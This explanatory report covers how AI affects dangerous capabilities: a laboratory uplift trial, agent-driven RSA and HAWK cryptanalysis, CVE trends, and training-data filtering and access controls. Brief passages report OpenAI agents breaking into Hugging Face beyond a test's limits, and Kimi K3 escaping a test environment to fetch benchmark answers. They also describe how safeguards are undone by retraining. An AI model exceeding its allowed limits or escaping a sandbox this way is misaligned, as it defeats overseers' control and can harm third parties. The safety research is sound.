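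## What trials and incidents show about dangerous techniques

Papers on altering viruses, breaking codes and attacking software are mostly public, but few people have the training to use them. AI could increase the danger without discovering anything new, by helping more people use these papers. Uplift trials test this by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Both groups can read the published research online, so any difference between them estimates what AI adds beyond access to the papers.

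### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest published trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked four hours a day, five days a week, from late June to late August 2025. Of these, 77 people, chosen at random, could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 could use the internet, including scientific papers and videos, but no AI.

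The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

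The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In the full group, the difference in success was not statistically significant for any single task. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

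The trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the main measure. Its results are compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it to a quarter. The trial's designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but the actual rates were lower. At those rates, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

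The internet group had a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to read whatever they liked, but 93% of them did not finish. This fits Collins's finding that nobody built the laser from written sources alone. However, more than half of the group learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, so some of what papers leave out may be easy to learn from a video.

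### How old the models were

The participants began with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and related models, and GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. All are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Better models could fix some of the recorded problems. The AI gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task it often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. Other problems came from how people used the AI. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than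 lighter users, so more time with the same models would not necessarily have helped.

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine. Even a participant who completed all five tasks would not have shown that they could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

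### Why written tests gave a different answer

Written tests had suggested that AI would help much more. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%. Active Site chose models for its trial partly because they did well on this test. Hardly any of the novices in the trial finished, even though they had access to a model that outscored specialists.

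One reason for the difference is that a test question comes from an expert who has already noticed the problem and described the relevant details in the right terms. A novice may not know that anything is wrong, or may describe the wrong detail.

Novices also have trouble telling good answers from bad ones, and may spend a week on a bad suggestion that an expert could ignore. If a project needed five correct answers and the user could not recognise mistakes, a model that was right 44% of the time would get all five right about 2% of the time. This exaggerates the problem, because the test questions are harder than most that come up in a laboratory, but a model can outscore the experts and still be wrong too often to rely on.

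Finally, some of the work is manual. A person can get instructions from a model for keeping a sample free of contamination, but still has to follow them for weeks without a mistake.

AI developers still use these tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives its model's results on 107 of the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out those that need images. It also includes a newer test of practical knowledge about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected. The human experts in that comparison answered only questions in their own fields, so their scores and the model's cover different questions. The report describes the virology test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

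A low score on a written test is fairly reassuring, since a model can't pass on knowledge it lacks. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but is little evidence of how much a beginner would learn from it. Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be much more informative than another written test.

### Skilled staff, organisation and secrecy

Past weapons programmes also provide evidence, and their members had far more than eight weeks. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, draws on archives and on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Specialised knowledge is especially valuable in this work because living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to handling. Ouagrham-Gormley concluded that lack of access to it was the greatest barrier to making biological weapons. *What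 are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) explains that this conclusion challenged the usual assumption that a programme's early acquisition stage matters most.

The Soviet programme had decades of state funding and tens of thousands of staff. It produced weapons, so the barrier is not absolute. But Ouagrham-Gormley thought its results were poor for its size and, in a chapter titled "Failed Integration", blamed its organisation. Researchers have to hand a weapon over to the people who produce it, and much of what those people need to know is in the researchers' heads.

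Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and science graduates, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. In an earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley found that the way people organised and managed the work, and their social environment, held back both small and large programmes. Secret programmes suffered most, because secrecy restricts the sharing of knowledge.

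Whether AI changes this is disputed. According to George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley thought it did not, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. The Active Site trial gives this some support, since its participants had to learn how to query the models as well as how to do the biology. But a secret group struggles mainly because it can't ask outsiders for help, and it can ask an AI model. A model that could diagnose a failed experiment as well as an experienced colleague would remove part of the barrier, though it would not make a badly run group work well together.

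Neither the history nor the trial can settle the question. The history covers only a handful of programmes, all from before language models existed. The trial's participants worked alone, so it did not test whether AI helps a team share what its members know.

### Factoring records with public software

Most of these obstacles disappear in cryptography. An agent can do the work on a computer, and often check it there too.

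RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Since 1991, cryptographers have measured this difficulty by trying to factor a published series of challenge numbers. In 2020 a French and American team used free software called CADO-NFS to factor an 829-bit number from the series. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), this took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one powerful processor core.

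The record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Lu used a known algorithm and an optimised version of CADO-NFS. Cognition's Devin agents helped rewrite the slowest parts for graphics chips, tune the settings and organise the computation. The computing was worth about $414,000. Lu estimated that the most expensive stage cost about a tenth of what it would have cost with the best methods previously made public.

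Sixteen days later, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People"* (2026). PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that agents had again adapted existing open-source software, and that Weis thinks many organisations with large numbers of such chips could break 1,024-bit keys. Current RSA keys normally have at least 2,048 bits and are still far too large to factor.

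Both records relied almost entirely on published work, including the algorithm and a program that implemented it well. The agents contributed the engineering, and they could time every change to see whether it helped. RECLAIM's agents also did best when they had the original authors' code. For anyone hoping to misuse the result, the main obstacle is now more the price of computing than the programming skill required.

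### From a new attack to a better one

The next case involved research too recent for a model to have learned thoroughly in training. In the autumn of 2026, a team of cryptographers built on an idea from 2007 and published a way to forge RSA signatures, in certain unusual circumstances, without factoring the key. For a 1,024-bit key, the computation took the equivalent of about 1,380 years on one core, compared with an estimated 500,000 to a million years for factoring, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The researchers wrote all the code by hand. One of them, Nadia Heninger, who had also worked on the 2020 record, said AI tools and graphics chips would "almost certainly" make the attack cheaper.

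Within weeks, Google DeepMind's agents had improved the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys and found that it also worked against some signatures with an extra layer of protection. A Russian news report describes a 1,600-fold improvement but also says that a test used 3.5 times less processor time. The 3.5 figure probably compares the attack with the human team's version, and the 1,600 figure compares it with factoring the key. By the human team's estimates, a 3.5-fold speedup of a 1,380-year computation would mean the attack needs about 1,300 to 2,500 times less computation than factoring.

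The agents seem to have built on a paper that had only just come out, but they may not have read it themselves. They worked with researchers from the French institute Inria and the University of California San Diego, where Heninger worked at the time of the 2020 record. Colleagues of the people who devised the attack could have told the agents exactly what to improve.

### A weakness in HAWK

The result that depended most clearly on the literature concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

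The agents had access to published cryptography papers and began by reviewing them extensively. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in a system of this type could use it in an attack, but they had not worked out whether HAWK contained a symmetry that an attacker could find. The agents found one, which cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's users would need keys twice as long to restore the original level of security.

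The situation resembled those Swanson described, since half of the argument had been published but nobody had connected it to HAWK. The agents had to work out the other half themselves, with a good deal of mathematics and many computer experiments. One of the two agents investigating the idea had already rejected it as infeasible when the other found a way to make it work. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment on open research questions, the agents gave up on their ideas too early and had no such partner to stop them.

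The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in this area, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. With Claude, this non-specialist did something that specialists had not managed in two years, so the case is also evidence of much larger uplift than Active Site found. The result required a very capable model, and the attack could be run from start to finish to prove that it worked. There was no control run without the papers, so the literature review's contribution is unknown.

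Anthropic's other main result, which was harder to check, concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in ten rounds in its standard 128-bit form, but researchers also study weakened versions with fewer rounds. Claude made the best attack of one type on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, extending a long line of papers that use the same technique. The attack remains impractical because it requires the target to encrypt an impossible number of chosen messages.

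Claude first refused to try, saying that this was the most studied cipher in existence and that there was nothing easy to find. Reading can discourage an agent as well as help it, because the literature on a famous problem mostly records experts' failed attempts to solve it. After a few messages telling it to aim higher, Claude found the main idea in three days. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the idea was right. They had to learn the field first, so a specialist might have been quicker, but nobody could check the attack by simply running it.

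### What defenders got from the same work

Neither of Anthropic's attacks threatened systems in use, and the purpose of a public review is to find weaknesses before people depend on a design. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers the result in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

A later set of results came closer to systems that people use. In November 2026 Anthropic gave outside cryptographers an early look at new mathematics about lattices, the structures behind several of the new quantum-resistant standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which includes some of those cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the resulting attack falls far short of breaking the standards. It needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best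 earlier attacks. Its importance is theoretical, because it suggests that larger keys would add less security than people had believed. The group expects others to improve the attack.

The same findings also strengthened the case for a different family of lattice systems, against which Anthropic had found no better attack. Defenders can use such results to decide what to adopt, but only if the people who find them share them. Anthropic, the first to look with a model this strong, shared its results. A government or criminal group with a similar model could have kept the HAWK attack secret and waited for the standard to come into use.

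### Twice as many recorded software flaws

Researchers and companies record software flaws in a public list, where each gets a CVE number. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes "a majority" of what the firm is seeing to AI. Some of the increase comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding old flaws that nobody had entered (Help Net Security, 2026, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*).

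Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck puts it at about 1.4%, and the figure has stayed steady through the year. This doesn't show that attackers have gained nothing from AI. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) defines the figure as the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period, divided by the number published in the same period. Many of the exploited flaws are old, and when the number published doubles, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws.

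| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded | 48,150 | 100,222 by 13 November |
| Flaws newly known to be exploited | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November |
| The second as a share of the first | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days (first half) |

The number of exploited flaws rose by more than half from 2025 to 2026, with six weeks of 2026 still to go. The 2025 count comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), and the 2026 count from Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Garrity counted only 495 in the first half of 2026. If Garrity's count and Clubic's use the same definition, the rate rose from about 80 a month to about 190 after June.

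That is a worrying increase, but it may partly reflect better detection. The American government's much shorter list of exploited flaws had shown no rise by July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). But attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the flaws recorded in 2026 could look more dangerous by 2028.

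Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Garrity concluded that the danger from AI had been real but modest, and overhyped. That was a reasonable reading of the first half of the year, but the later count of exploited flaws suggests it slightly understated the danger.

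### How quickly attackers use what they read

Finding a new flaw mostly involves examining code, so the number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of how well attackers use published research. A better measure is how long they take to exploit a flaw after its description is published. They have to find the description, interpret it and build a working attack from it, which is similar to how an AI agent uses a paper.

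The median time fell by a third, from 120 days to 80, and VulnCheck has measured even shorter times since the summer. It recorded one attempted attack an hour and 40 minutes after the flaw's details appeared in the US government's database. Business Standard quotes a security company's estimate that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. Both sets of figures fell, although they differ so much that they must measure different things.

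AI is a plausible cause, since language models are especially good at writing a program from a clear description, but none of these figures separates its effect from other causes, such as attackers watching the databases more closely. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reviews thousands of public write-ups that claim to show how to exploit a flaw. Fake AI-written examples have become common for well-known flaws, and the most common reason for rejecting a write-up is that it contains no attack code. A novice who relied on such write-ups would waste a lot of time, like the trial participants who ordered the wrong materials.

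Agents can sometimes carry out attacks without a novice directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test that went beyond its intended limits. Business Standard reported that this took hours, when a person would probably have needed weeks. The incident is strong evidence that agents can attack real systems, but not that they learned how to do so from papers.

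Defenders have the same tools as attackers and usually see the code first, so they can fix flaws before attackers find them, which protects anyone who installs the update. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one July update to its Chrome browser. Mozilla's engineers used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single version of Firefox.

Many people don't install security fixes, and sometimes no fix exists. Clubic describes a controller for supermarket refrigerators whose manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes months before VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it. Attackers are already using two of them. Even where someone is willing to write fixes, finding flaws has become much faster than checking and repairing them. In January, the volunteer project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports because AI-generated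 ones were overwhelming its small team.

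## Whether withholding or filtering research would help

If AI systems or their users gain abilities from published research, keeping some of that research from them should reduce those abilities. AI developers can leave papers out of a model's training data, and journals, funders and governments can limit what becomes public. Leaving papers out of training also provides evidence about where an ability comes from, because if a model does worse at a task without a set of documents, those documents probably contributed to its ability.

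### A model that never read the papers

The most detailed public test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological weapons.

Their filter had to sort hundreds of millions of documents without using much computing power. A language model listed technical terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, and a simple program searched every training document for them. About 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged, so they stayed in. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then check the other 8% for documents flagged by mistake. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this check and deleted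 the whole 8%. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The models had 6.9 billion weights, which was small even for 2025. The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, but their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

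This result is good evidence that the models' knowledge of the subject came from the deleted documents. Experiments that only block an agent's access to papers can't show this. However, the questions tested factual knowledge, and the models were too weak to work as agents, so the experiment did not measure how much filtering would reduce an agent's ability to do laboratory work.

### Giving the papers back

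O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models the missing information in the prompt. They had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An agent with a browser can put a paper into its own prompt, so filtering its training data won't stop it from using what it finds.

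The test was easy, though, because Claude wrote the questions so that a non-expert could answer them with the abstract at hand. Someone who has never studied virology can copy a fact from a virology paper without being able to repeat the experiment. A filtered model may likewise struggle to rebuild or adapt a method without the background, or may not know what to search for. O'Brien and colleagues did not test these harder steps, so filtering may hinder an agent with internet access more than their result suggests.

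They also argue that a model adds little when dangerous information is easy to find online, because a person could search for it too. This is true of a model that only repeats what it finds, but less true of one that can explain a paper to a novice and correct the novice's mistakes, which is the kind of help uplift trials try to measure.

Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did stop models from using the abstracts. It is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. But its effect faded quickly when the researchers trained the models further on harmless encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the dangerous subject. Using both safeguards together worked better than either alone, but no model withstood an attack that combined retraining on the dangerous subject with supplying the abstract.

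Retraining is a problem mainly for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, while the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. That is a large improvement, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the right documents were available.

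O'Brien and colleagues expect the documents to be the harder part. They note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That cost may fall as agents get better at finding and sorting papers, which could weaken this safeguard too.

### Filtering larger models, and models of proteins

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some already leave out viral data as a precaution. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins.

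Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found the same trend in language models with up to 1.8 billion weights. This is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger, though the trend may not continue at that scale.

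The protection was uneven and easy to remove. In the largest model, performance clearly fell for only one family of viruses, the retroviruses. Training that model on the missing proteins cost between $47 and $79 and restored its language-modelling performance. The sequences came from a public database, so the retraining was not limited by the shortage of good documents that O'Brien and colleagues were relying on.

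Researchers have also tried to control dangerous knowledge without deleting the documents. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method of training a model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of its weights. The developer can delete that part before release and keep a complete version for trusted users. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training data with a marker in front of each, so that the model can learn the science and still refuse dangerous requests. This may suit a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it seems less suitable for open weights, because anyone who can train away the refusals can get the knowledge.

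### Cutting a model's hacking skills

Hacking is harder to filter than virology because much of it is ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

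*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes tasks that gave an agent a program's code, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to write a working attack. Moonshot had not set out to teach the model to hack, but the skill grew as the company scaled up training. It came partly from security material mixed in with general text and partly from security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

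The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, so the removed material had helped. But the released model kept about 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3. The filter may have missed some relevant material, and general programming skill probably carries over to hacking. Moonshot's Kimi announcement also describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new model would have started with whatever hacking ability K3 already had.

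O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Moonshot's result fits this, because a fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few papers, while a model can learn to reason about code from millions of harmless programs.

The filtering also made little difference to what attackers could download. Moonshot reported that an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts the filtered Kimi model only a few points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

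The measure would achieve more if every developer of strong open models adopted it. Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Tencent had also reduced its new model's hacking ability and that Alibaba had not released the weights of its latest flagship model. China's government had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Keeping the weights private is a stronger measure than filtering, because outsiders can't retrain a model without its weights.

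### Facts that no document states

Removing every document that states a fact may not be enough if a model can work the fact out from what remains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and hidden cities with made-up names. For example, one statement put "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not simply pick a nearby city.

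None of the training statements identified City 50337 as Paris, but the distances in them, taken together, ruled out any other city. When the researchers asked for the real names of five such hidden cities, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also often pick out a typical local food. They did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again, so they had apparently worked out the locations during training.

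The ability was unreliable. In another task, where the models had to state the rule behind an unnamed arithmetic function from its inputs and outputs, they managed simple rules such as adding 14 but struggled with more complicated ones. They also had about 5,000 statements for each hidden city, while ordinary training data might contain only a few hints about a censored fact, scattered among irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so the ability may grow with better models.

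Later results are mixed. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught models pairs of invented facts, such as the name of a person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models did no better than chance at combining them if they had to answer immediately, but often succeeded if they could reason in writing first.

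Deep Ignorance also tests whether models can infer filtered facts from the rest of their training data, because its filtered models still trained on a good deal of ordinary science. They did not infer enough to beat chance on the harder test, though they were small. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models did recover some of the missing information, since they improved at predicting mutations in viral proteins without training on any such proteins.

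Modern agents reason in writing and can search for missing facts, so they don't depend on making these connections during training. They could also connect two papers, as Swanson did. A filter for dangerous documents would pass both papers because neither is dangerous without the other.

### Keeping research out of print

Restricting research at its source could affect both what models learn and what agents can look up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), defining an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguished the danger of specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, from the danger of a general idea that someone else could develop. Such an idea can remain in a paper's title even after censors remove the data.

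Bostrom also described attention hazards, where the danger comes from pointing out which information matters. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. A public list of papers too dangerous for AI training would create the same hazard by showing which papers matter.

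The best-known attempt to censor a scientific result began in 2011, the year Bostrom's paper appeared. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to Science and Nature. That December, a board that advises the American government on biosecurity made its first request of this kind, recommending that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

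Supporters of full publication argued that health agencies needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics replied that few people needed them, and that an accident or an attack could start a pandemic. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March, after seeing revised versions, the American board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within a few months.

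One reason for the reversal was that nobody had a working system for giving the details only to the scientists who needed them. Fouchier had also described the work at a conference before the board considered it, so part of the information was already public. If censors act only when a paper reaches a journal, the researchers have already done the experiment and talked about it.

The papers are now among the material that AI developers try to filter. One of WMDP-Bio's sample questions is about changes seen when H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. The 2012 decision about the two papers therefore affected what language models could learn more than ten years later.

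### Access in tiers

Proposals from 2026 try to supply the system that was missing in 2012. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into risk levels, with stricter controls at higher levels. Co-author Jaspreet Pannu told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where anyone can download it anonymously. Pannu also said that developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky, so those who leave out viral data are guessing.

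NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same idea to the software. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would have the developers of the riskier tools check who their users are and whether they have a legitimate purpose. The published data would stay public, but these checks could stop some people from using a trained model to exploit it.

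Both proposals work better for future data than for data already published, because copies of public databases and the models trained on them are already all over the world. Jaime Yassif of NTI therefore suggests concentrating on the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years to train stronger models. Yassif also considers it an open question how broad the limits would have to be, and whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough. The protein experiments are relevant here because the filtered models still learned something about viral proteins from non-viral ones.

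The case for openness is strongest in medicine. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists posted the virus's genome online. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how tiered access to data would have worked in those weeks. Even a few days' delay for approvals would have mattered, and scientists in poorer countries or at unknown institutions might have waited longest. Supporters of tiered access can reply that governments could make an exception for outbreaks and approve laboratories in advance. That would help, but somebody would have to recognise the emergency quickly, and the first people to notice a useful pattern in the data may not have been approved.

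Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Chemists were able to question A-Lab's new materials because its results were public. Approved scientists could still check work in a restricted archive, but fewer people would look, and an error in dangerous research could itself be dangerous. In computer security, openness helps defenders fix flaws that others have found, and Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect old software. The argument that openness helps defenders is weaker in biology, because a vaccine takes months or years to reach people, while a security fix may take a day.

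The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes US guidance for federally funded scientists to deposit their data in open repositories, with security matched to the data's sensitivity. Tiered access would extend that principle, and most published biology would presumably stay open. How much this would hinder science depends on how accurately someone can identify the dangerous part, and that accuracy also limits how well a filter can work.

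### What each measure stops

The measures differ in whether they affect what a model has learned in training, what an agent can look up, or neither.

| Measure | Learned knowledge | Looked-up knowledge | How people or agents could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Reduces it | No direct effect | Supply the documents or retrain the model |
| Circuit breaking | Suppresses it | Makes it harder to use | Retrain the model |
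| Blocking an agent's web access | No effect | Stops it while the block holds | Break out, or have a person supply the papers |
| Taking down a published paper | No effect on existing models | Stops it only if no copies remain | Find a copy |
| Withholding research before publication | Keeps it out of public training data | Stops it for outsiders | Leak it or discover it again |
| Limiting access to a tool | No effect | No effect | Build or copy a similar tool |

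Filtering and web blocks each stop some of what the other misses, so a developer could use both. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version of this for models that run on a company's own computers. The company would filter dangerous subjects out of the training data, then let the model consult a private database on those subjects when it works for trusted users. This would control access by using the main weakness of filtering, which is that a model can still use information it looks up. But it depends on the model being unable to get around the web block, and Constantin notes that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

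None of these experiments removed AI research from a model's training, so they don't directly test whether filtering could prevent self-improvement. Filtering AI research would probably be much harder than filtering virology. A developer can list the terms that mark a paper about dangerous viruses, but a method that improves an AI system could come from almost any field. The hospital's paper on ward charts and Fisher's 1958 paper on grouping numbers both look harmless. A filter strict enough to catch them would also remove much of statistics and computer science, which would make the model worse at other tasks.

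Withholding new AI papers would be more practical, and companies already keep some of their best methods secret, though their own agents can still use them. Outside agents could rediscover some of these methods by trial and error. On well-studied problems, cutting off the literature would probably reduce an agent's performance only slightly, since access to it helped little in the academic comparisons.
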